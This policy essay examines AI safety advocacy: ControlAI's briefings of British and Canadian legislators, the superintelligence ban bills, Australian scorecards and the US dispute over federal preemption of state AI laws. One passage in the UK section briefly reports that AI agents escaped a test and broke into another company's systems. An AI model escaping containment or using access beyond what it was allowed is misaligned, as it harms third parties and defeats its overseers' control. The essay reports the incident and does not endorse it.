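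The group can still be fair about evidence. It can publish test results that embarrass a state-backed laboratory, disclose its funders, and give Chinese and foreign readers the same account of the risks. Anyone who reads both languages can fairly easily check whether the accounts match by comparing the group's Chinese and English reports. It is much harder to check whether the group publishes embarrassing results. A group that criticises the government could lose its access or have to close, so an outsider who finds no criticism cannot tell whether the group had no complaint or was afraid to make one.

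### Neutrality among governments

Member governments of the United Nations may disagree about AI even when the political parties within each country do not. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit in Geneva, advises diplomats and UN staff on AI. It sent proposals to the consultations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that UN members adopted in September 2024. In the Compact, members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025.

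The Institute can show that it took part, but it would have a much harder time claiming credit for the panel, because the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had recommended one and comparisons with the climate panel had been common for years. To make a convincing case for adoption, the Institute would need to identify a specific feature of the panel, such as how it chooses its members, that appeared first in its proposal and then in a government's amendment. Evidence of changed conduct would have to come later, from governments that acted differently because of something the panel reported.

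For a group at the UN, the nearest equivalent of party neutrality is to favour no country or bloc. It could offer the same briefing to the American, Chinese and Kenyan missions and publish what it told them. It should also disclose any money from governments, since a briefing paid for by one side of a negotiation raises the same doubts as one paid for by an AI company. Equal access may take extra work, because a large mission can send its own AI specialist while a small one may have a single diplomat covering technology, trade and health. Spending more time with the small mission helps that country negotiate on more equal terms, but larger countries may not regard this as neutral.

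## Does briefing legislators of all parties lead to law?

NIST and ISO can only recommend rules, but a parliament can force companies to follow them. ControlAI, the London safety group, has run the best-documented campaign to turn briefings into an AI safety law. It began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024. It wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence because it thinks nobody could control such a system.

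### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI's staff start by writing to legislators they have never met. If a legislator agrees to meet, the staff explain why many AI scientists fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask the legislator to sign a short public statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly about the danger, and eventually to call debates, propose amendments or introduce bills.

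*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes more than 150 meetings that García Martínez held for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. In 126 of the 140 introductory meetings, she spoke to a parliamentarian and not just an assistant. The first ten supporters took the most work. MPs and assistants who saw the draft statement told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and the earliest signatories could not point to colleagues who had already signed. Support then grew steadily with the number of briefings until there were about 40 or 50 supporters. After that, supporters began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues, and meetings became easier to get.

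By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members did the parliamentary work and held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they came to a meeting, about 48.5 per cent signed.

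That rate leaves out everyone who ignored the email, and people who accept a meeting are probably more open to the argument. If ControlAI wrote to 1,000 legislators, met 100 and persuaded 48, its success rate would be 48 per cent among those it met but 4.8 per cent among those it wrote to.

Many signatures also came without a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with new people who did not yet support the campaign, a rate of 48.5 per cent would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so probably came by email or through colleagues. Few came from constituent pressure. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these directly produced only five to ten signatures.

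García Martínez found that a legislator's background, such as knowing computer science or having a child who worked in technology, mattered more than party. She had expected meetings with Labour and Conservative politicians to feel quite different. She tells advocates never to use an argument they could not repeat to another party. This rule is stricter than the advice to adapt the emphasis and keep the policy the same, and it seems to have hindered ControlAI little in Britain, where the parties had not yet taken opposite positions on superintelligence.

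### Eight other campaigns

The assessment calls ControlAI's campaign one of the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. Its two authors declare a conflict of interest, as both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft. ControlAI publishes the signatories' names, so outsiders can check how many there are, but the ranking depends on which eight campaigns the authors chose and what they counted.

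The closest comparisons are the People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on EU membership; Zero Hour, which has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020; and the Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005. The monthly rates below are calculated from lgonza's totals.

| Campaign | Supporters counted | Months | Supporters per month |
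|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 | 7.8 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 | 5.8 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, MPs only | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, MPs and peers | 246 | 66 | 3.7 |
| Big Ask, MPs only | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

ControlAI's monthly rate is higher than the People's Pledge's only if the count includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, whom the People's Pledge figure leaves out. Among MPs, the People's Pledge was about two and a half times as fast. The 16 months start in December 2024, but García Martínez says she began asking for signatures in September. Counting from September lowers ControlAI's overall rate to 6.3 a month and its Westminster rate to 4.7.

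The People's Pledge had large advantages over ControlAI. A poll before its launch found that 61 per cent of the public wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI started. Recruiting 46 MPs to an unfamiliar and alarming cause may well be harder than recruiting 87 to a popular one.

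The claim that ControlAI did this with fewer resources than its rivals is weaker. ControlAI gained about 1.9 Westminster supporters a month for each of its three parliamentary staff. Zero Hour had only one or two such staff and gained between 1.9 and 3.7 a month for each, though it also had more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs.

Two of these three campaigns got what they asked for. Parliament passed a law for a referendum on EU membership in 2015, nearly five years after the People's Pledge began, though by then the Conservatives had won an election on a promise to hold one. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after Friends of the Earth began its campaign, and the bill became law in 2008. The campaign's 412 signatures were on an early day motion, a formal statement that takes an MP almost no effort to sign, so lgonza is right to treat them as a weaker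 commitment. But they came from 64 per cent of the House of Commons, and about 200,000 people had written to their MPs. Both successful campaigns had strong public support, whereas ControlAI, by lgonza's account, started with little public pressure behind it.

### What a signatory agrees to

The authors rate ControlAI's request as a high level of commitment. The full text in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than that rating suggests. It begins by stating that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders have said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A legislator can sign this part without believing that extinction is likely, because those people did say it. But signatories also personally assert that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security.

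The statement then calls on Britain to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto. Members of both parties therefore have a comfortable reason to sign, since Labour MPs can ask their party to keep its word and Conservatives can point out that it has not.

The statement mentions no bill and no ban. ControlAI used to offer legislators a "surgical" bill to regulate advanced AI, and García Martínez says that its conversations moved towards prohibition as legislators came to understand the issue. This is a reasonable way to teach people about a new subject, but it doesn't show that all 125 signatories support a ban. A signatory might, for instance, want compulsory testing and oppose a ban.

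The 32 members of devolved legislatures can add publicity, but they can't vote at Westminster, which is responsible for national security. Many of the roughly 46 MPs sit in opposition parties. Their support shows that the campaign is cross-party and might protect a future law from repeal, but they can't outvote a government that has its own majority.

### Ministers and backbenchers

Most British laws start as government bills. Ministers decide what those bills contain, government managers largely decide when the Commons debates them, and party whips tell the governing party's MPs how to vote. ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers, the members who hold no government post and have the least control over these decisions.

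AI companies concentrated on ministers. Using official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and industry, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI. The department responsible for AI held 314 of the industry meetings, about five a week, and none with ControlAI. In that department's AI meetings, industry participants outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1.

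The paper says this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it compares the companies' main activity with one that ControlAI hardly attempted. A fair comparison would include the companies' meetings with backbenchers, which MPs don't have to disclose. Many of the 530 meetings may also have been about data centres or hospital software rather than safety rules. The figures do show that ministers heard far more from companies than from anyone else while deciding whether to keep Labour's promise.

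ControlAI had a practical reason to choose backbenchers, since an MP with two to five staff and no expert on AI will often welcome a briefing, whereas a minister has a department of advisers and many other people seeking meetings. ControlAI also briefed the Prime Minister's office, but the outcome is not public.

### From debates to an amendment

Signatories first used their positions to get the subject discussed. In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for "the support it is giving me" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

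Ministers promised very little in reply. In a written answer in December 2025, a minister had already said that the possibility of superintelligence must be taken seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In February 2026, after both debates, Lord Leong, speaking for the government, told peers that it would legislate "where necessary" and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). In July, another minister, asked about AI legislation, mentioned a coming "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

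One parliamentarian had interrupted García Martínez to ask what he or she could do about the problem. By March 2026 ControlAI could point to a clause proposed for a government bill already before Parliament, on the cyber security of essential services. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed the clause, and ControlAI helped draft it. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. Using a government bill was clever because the government had already found time for the bill.

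The clause would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) requires reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre has caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network. It also requires a reasonable likelihood of severe harm, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or loss of life.

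Suppose an AI agent in a data centre near Slough got into the electricity grid's control systems. The minister could order the data centre's operator to switch it off without first finding out whether a person had told it to attack. If the agent were running in Virginia, a British order to a British data centre would not stop it.

The Commons had still not considered the clause on 3 June. It debated other proposed additions to the bill on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Later that summer, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel urged the House of Lords to take the idea forward, which implies that MPs had not accepted it.

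Ministers then showed some interest in a similar power. In early September they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). This was less than six months after Sobel proposed his clause, so his proposal could have had some influence. But in July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That incident alone could have persuaded ministers that they needed emergency powers, and Sobel used it to argue for his clause.

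ControlAI's best claim to influence is that it had the text of a clause ready when the incident happened. The Center for AI Policy had hoped its model bill would be useful in the same way in America. If ministers publish a power that uses the clause's definition of an emergency, ControlAI's case will be much stronger.

Two other signatories, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, who founded the children's rights group 5Rights, proposed a smaller change in the Lords. They wanted to add "an AI product or service" to the cyber bill's definition of a digital service. In their note in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, they explain that they wanted to probe whether the definition covers generative AI. Peers often propose such changes to make a minister answer a question on the record, without expecting to win a vote. If the definition does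 cover generative AI, companies such as OpenAI might have to report serious cyber incidents to a British regulator. Both peers worked on technology law long before ControlAI existed, so their signatures are no reason to credit ControlAI with this amendment.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes its main provisions. The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage British security by evading or overpowering human authorities. Developers who broke the ban could face large fines or prison. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban.

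The ban covers systems based on what they could do, so an inspector would need to recognise a dangerous system before it was finished. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting precursors to superintelligence. In Canada, campaigners for a ban gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. A broad definition of that precursor could affect coding tools that AI companies already use, while a narrow one could miss a dangerous system.

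On the day Sobel introduced the ban, the government refused to back it but said it was exploring narrower action on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026).

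This letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the earlier statement, because its signatories endorsed a particular bill after the government had rejected it. The Labour MPs who signed openly disagreed with their own leaders, but they risked little because they did not have to vote against the party whip.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. It guarantees publicity but provides almost no time for debate. The Commons sets aside some Fridays for backbenchers' bills, known as private members' bills, and the MPs who did best in an annual ballot go first. At the end of the day, the clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can stop a bill from going further that day by shouting "Object".

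Signatures help little at that point, as Zero Hour's experience shows. The Climate and Nature Bill had far more parliamentary supporters than ControlAI's statement, but an objection on a Friday in 2025 delayed its debate until 29 May 2026, according to Westminster Brief. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November 2026. Nobody seems to have reported a debate or vote on it that day, so its last confirmed stage is its introduction in September.

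At the end of November, Burnham took up part of the letter's request about the G20. He told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency. His four "guardrails" include telling the public about risks and letting independent experts check developers' work, but not a ban on superintelligence, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

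Burnham agreed with ControlAI about the danger and about where governments should discuss it. But he attributed his concern to other sources, including a briefing from the AI Security Institute and calls with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had also just forced some government services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Two years of briefings may have contributed to the compact, but any of these other events could have been enough to prompt it.

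### Canada

Canada's Parliament works much like Britain's. Party discipline is strict, the government controls most of the timetable, and few backbench bills become law. One ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers there in nine months, and lgonza says the meetings led to several hearings on the risks of superintelligence.

At one of these, a witness named Leahy urged the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee to back a domestic ban on developing superintelligence and negotiations for an international one. A witness before a Senate committee also called for a ban, describing superintelligence as a threat to democracy and human survival, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026). A hearing puts witnesses' testimony on the public record and gives them a chance to persuade members who would not have answered an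 email. But the committee can only recommend a law, and ministers may ignore the recommendation.

In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, an online safety bill that would give companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. Two advocates called it a good start but wanted more, according to rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). The bill deals with harm from chatbots that people already use, so it is little evidence that ControlAI's briefings on extinction influenced ministers.

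Even government support does not guarantee that a bill will become law. An earlier federal AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, had been before Parliament for more than two years when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended the session in January 2025. The suspension ended every unfinished government bill, and signatures from other parties could not have saved this one.

### Washington without party orders

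American legislators have more freedom than British ones. A senator can write a bill, recruit co-sponsors from the other party and vote against her own leaders without losing her place in the party. A successful briefing should therefore have more effect in Washington than at Westminster. Two weeks after Sobel's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used this freedom to unveil their own bill to ban superintelligence, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

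But legislators themselves are harder to reach. With just over one full-time employee on this work in America, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months. In Britain, nine out of ten of García Martínez's first briefings were with a parliamentarian. Congressional staff do much of the work on legislation, so meeting them is useful, but they cannot promise a vote.

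The Center for AI Policy had tried a similar approach earlier, with a fuller legislative programme than ControlAI's first British statement. It briefed congressional offices, wrote a model bill for licensing and overseeing the most powerful AI systems, and endorsed other people's bills if they had co-sponsors from both parties. García Martínez quotes its director, Jason Green-Lowe, as saying that in December 2024 at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Green-Lowe also said that one House member did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model reaches its answers.

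Five months after the whistleblower meetings, Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, with co-sponsors from both parties. The timing is consistent with the Center's account, but former OpenAI employees and whistleblower organisations had been asking for the same protection, so it is impossible to say how much the Center contributed. No member of Congress appears to have sponsored the Center's own model bill.

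The Center closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though many worked on taxes, privacy and other subjects. Donors may have doubted the Center's methods or simply preferred to fund research, so their decision is weak evidence about whether briefings work.

García Martínez found that supporters were hardest to win at the beginning and much easier to win after the first 40 or 50, which shows why funding matters so much to this kind of advocacy. A group that runs out of money before then has paid for the slowest part of the campaign and never reaches the easier part. Its contacts also leave with its staff, whereas a company that loses a lobbyist can hire another the next month.

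### Scorecards in Australia

Australian advocates tried to get commitments from parties before the winner of the May 2025 federal election took control of the legislative timetable. Before the vote, a coalition called Australians for AI Safety published a scorecard of the parties' positions. The coalition asked mainly for a national AI safety institute and an AI law with binding duties for developers.

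Scoring the parties makes more sense than collecting individual signatures in a country with strong party discipline. The governing Labor Party can expel a member of Parliament who votes against it, so a promise from the party is worth far more than one from a sympathetic backbencher. A scorecard also reaches voters and costs much less than 160 meetings.

A scorecard is harder to keep fair, though. A small party that will never govern can accept every request because it won't have to find the money or deal with angry companies. A large party has to be more careful. So even a scorecard compiled without bias may favour small parties.

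Labor won the election and announced an AI safety institute that November. A week later it published a national AI plan that relied mainly on existing laws and dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. The scorecard may have helped win the institute, but Australia had already signed an international statement supporting such institutes at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The institute was also the easier request to grant, because it needed a budget but placed no new duty on any company.

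## Broad coalitions or narrow bargains in the fight over US state laws

American advocates have had more success than Australian ones in getting binding rules on AI, mostly from the states. Companies that dislike those rules want Congress to pre-empt them by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

A safety group can respond by joining everyone else who opposes pre-emption, whatever their reasons, or it can offer to accept some pre-emption in return for federal rules on the most advanced models. That trade would anger many of its allies, who depend on state laws about children, jobs or artists' voices and would gain little from rules about catastrophic risk.

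### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 a House committee approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the ban would have spared laws that apply to everyone but replaced the others with essentially nothing. Safety groups had no reason to accept the ban because it offered them nothing in return.

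Child-safety groups, artists and consumer advocates also opposed the ban. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a joint letter to Congress, lists hiring, housing, health care and policing among the areas where states had begun to protect residents. Another letter came from 260 legislators across all 50 states. According to Encode, a Democratic state senator from South Dakota led it with Brandon Guffey, the South Carolina Republican who later spoke at the launch of Alliance for Better Future. Republican governors also wrote to the Senate majority leader on 27 June, according to the record of a House Judiciary Committee hearing. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

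That count probably overstates how many senators disliked the ban. Leicht suggests that the "tech right", technology investors and officials allied with Trump, stopped fighting for it once the debate drew wide attention and defeat looked likely. Once the ban had lost, senators who had favoured it had little to gain by voting for it.

Safety groups were part of the winning coalition, but there is little evidence that they decided the result, and the coalition might well have won without them. The legislators who signed the letter wrote about children's safety online, scams against older people and harm to patients. A Republican governor who wants to protect his state's powers has a reason to join without hearing from researchers about extinction. To show that a safety group decided the result, someone would have to name the senators it won over and show that there were enough of them to change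 the outcome.

### An order instead of a law

House Republicans tried again to pre-empt state AI laws in November 2025. According to the Center for American Progress' *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption*, their leaders considered using the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The text released on 7 December did not include pre-emption.

Four days later Trump signed an executive order on the subject. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main threats. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

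A state may weaken a law to avoid a fight. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

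Other states went ahead with AI laws. Illinois passed one requiring audits of the largest developers, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary in June, with almost 70 per cent of the vote. A safety group that refuses to trade away state laws therefore keeps something valuable, though the White House can make those laws harder to pass and defend.

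In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht describes talk of a "grand bargain" at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley in the autumn of 2025. Under it, safety advocates would get federal rules for the most advanced models, and people who wanted faster progress would get broad pre-emption of the state laws they opposed. Many of those present had fought each other over SB 1047 the year before, and each side suspected the other of planning to cheat.

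In a January letter, Americans for Prosperity (2026) and other free-market groups asked Congress to pre-empt state laws temporarily while it worked on a lasting national law. The proposal shows why safety advocates might worry, since companies would have received their half of the bargain at once while safety groups would have had to wait for theirs.

### What the Trahan-Obernolte draft offered

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the ten-year ban, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined both halves. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so the draft would have met Green-Lowe's test of having co-sponsors from both sides. Bullock, who studies AI law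 at the think tank LawAI, writes that Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would require the largest developers of advanced models to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. CAISI, the government's centre for testing advanced AI, would license the organisations that judge whether a developer has reduced its risks enough. State attorneys general could help enforce these rules. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

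Bullock thinks these rules would improve on the state laws they copy. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the law gives the state no explicit power to add detailed rules. An auditor who finds too many faults may lose customers to a more relaxed competitor. Under the draft, CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke a bad auditor's licence. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety plan, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one, whereas the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard.

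He also found two gaps in the draft. If an auditor reported that a developer's safeguards were useless, the draft did not clearly give anyone the power to make the developer improve them. It also protected employees who reported a breach of federal law, but not those who reported dangers that were legal. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both.

In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. They could still regulate how people sell and use AI products, and they would keep general laws on matters such as civil rights, product liability and privacy. Trahan's office said the draft would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models into national rules. It named only two other laws that would lose force, California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of the state's watermarking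 law.

### Where development ends

Critics thought the list would turn out much longer, because a rule about a finished product can require a company to change how it trains the model. For example, a state law that forbids chatbots to encourage suicide regulates what a chatbot says to users after it has been trained. But if a company can comply only by training the model differently, its lawyers can argue that the law regulates development and that the state may not enforce it.

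Bullock expects courts to be receptive to this kind of argument. The phrase "specifically regulating" has never appeared in a federal pre-emption law, so nobody can be sure how judges would read it. But the Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from regulating. By the same reasoning, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override Idaho's law on chatbots.

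More than 130 organisations argued in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter to congressional leaders, that a company might not even need to win in court. They wrote that an attorney general with a small budget would hesitate to bring a case that meant years of litigation against some of the richest companies in the world.

### Why safety groups refused

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the policy group that Brad Carson leads, rejected the draft the day it came out. Carson complained that the draft turned the current floor for state laws into a ceiling. MacKenzie reports in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that the group had started advertising against pre-emption in Massachusetts that week. It had also spent the previous month collecting petitions there with Encode, Public Citizen and others. The campaign therefore began before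 the public could read what the draft offered in exchange for pre-emption.

In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation says it would never oppose a thoughtful federal law merely for being modest. It objects that the draft had no substantive safety requirements for models and would stop states from adding any. The first objection is a little harsh, since the draft let auditors judge whether a developer had reduced its risks to an acceptable level. But given the gap that Bullock found, a developer might have been able to ignore the auditors.

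The Alliance for Secure AI joined unions, musicians, voice actors and child-safety campaigners in signing the 130-group letter, which Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced on 18 June. The signatories called the proposals on audits and state enforcement legitimate, and asked Congress to pass them without pre-emption. In August the Alliance's senior policy manager argued in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that the country needed a federal law. The Alliance therefore wanted federal rules, but not in exchange for pre-empting state laws.

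In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states also signed a letter against the draft, compared with 260 from all 50 states the year before. Fiefia, who signed it, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the draft argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. Erin Houchin, one of its Republican backers, said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that the country should not regulate itself into falling behind China. Leading the Future also wants a single federal law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about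 $600 billion by 2035. Almost all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

A better argument for national rules, specific to training, is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's rule on training can bind people whose own legislators rejected it. A federal agency can also hire experts no state could afford.

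Conflict between state laws is a weaker argument in this case. Bullock says the transparency rules for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical. In December, the trade group's president, Matt Schruers, illustrated conflicting duties with online safety laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data needed for them. Those laws mostly concern products in use, so the draft would have left that conflict in place.

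In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan also presented the draft as the work of a Republican and a Democrat, and argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

### A coalition that can only block

In *The Flood*, Leicht criticises the safety groups for rejecting the draft so forcefully. He thinks they were betting that Congress would offer a better deal later, because states would keep passing laws and voters would care more about AI each year. He thinks they were also betting on the broad alliance that had fought the ten-year ban. He argues that this alliance is good at stopping things, but that its child-safety groups, unions and populists would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on advanced models. A safety group that depends on these allies would therefore lose them if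 it accepted such a trade.

He objects most to the advertisements against Trahan. He says they did not mention the draft's safety rules, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. A legislator who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or jobs may conclude that any new idea will lead to an advertisement against her in her own district. Carson's role in the Public First super PACs makes this worse.

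Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass. He names no legislator the campaign scared off, so the damage he describes is plausible but unproven. He also calls both bets reasonable, and mainly wants donors to fund other safety groups that could make different ones.

The groups can reply that they would have given up laws already in force for a promise. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would have overseen the new rules, and Bullock notes that Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety. Congress might never have funded the expansion of CAISI. Unlike Congress, states have shown that they can pass laws on advanced models. Bullock called the draft the best federal plan yet for such models but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He worried most about losing the stronger laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029.

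### Pricing the trade

The table uses invented values, measured in points, to show how two people could agree about the federal rules but disagree about the trade. The two columns differ only in how many state laws the courts would let the bill override.

| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules, if officials enforce them well | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that they do | 60% | 60% |
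| Expected value of federal rules | 6 | 6 |
| State rules kept by refusing the trade | 4 | 8 |
| Net gain if the bill passes | 2 | −2 |
| Chance that it passes | 50% | 50% |
| Expected gain | 1 | −1 |
| Cost of losing allies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of accepting the trade | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The bill's chance of passage matters because the group may lose its allies as soon as it endorses the trade, while states lose their rules only if the bill passes. In the narrow column, accepting makes sense only if the bill has more than a 25 per cent chance of passing. In the broad column, accepting doesn't make sense whatever the chance, because the group is worse off if the bill passes.

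Under a narrow reading, the group breaks even by accepting if it thinks enforcement is 50 per cent likely. Under a broad reading, it needs to be 90 per cent sure, which would be hard to justify with a sceptical commerce secretary in charge. Leicht would add a penalty for refusing, since legislators may stop making offers. If that penalty is 1 point, accepting is worth 1.5 points under the narrow reading but still loses half a point under the broad one.

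Given these figures, the decision depends on how much state law the group would give up, including laws no state has passed yet. This fits Bullock's view of his own field, that an overwhelming majority of safety advocates would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly overridden only the three state laws on advanced models.

### The offer at the end of 2026

Obernolte and Trahan soon divided the draft into smaller bills. On 23 July they introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower pre-emption. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would expressly protect state laws on children and on the use of AI. The bill came five weeks after the coalition's letters and addressed part of their complaint, though Bullock had also asked for narrower pre-emption.

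According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven other bills containing most of the original package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

Then Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let any state law stand if it protected people better than the federal one. The 130 groups had requested this federal floor in June. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. She had not released the full text, and neither the original draft nor the FRONTIER Act had become law. Unfinished bills expire when the new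 Congress meets in January, so she would have to introduce hers again.

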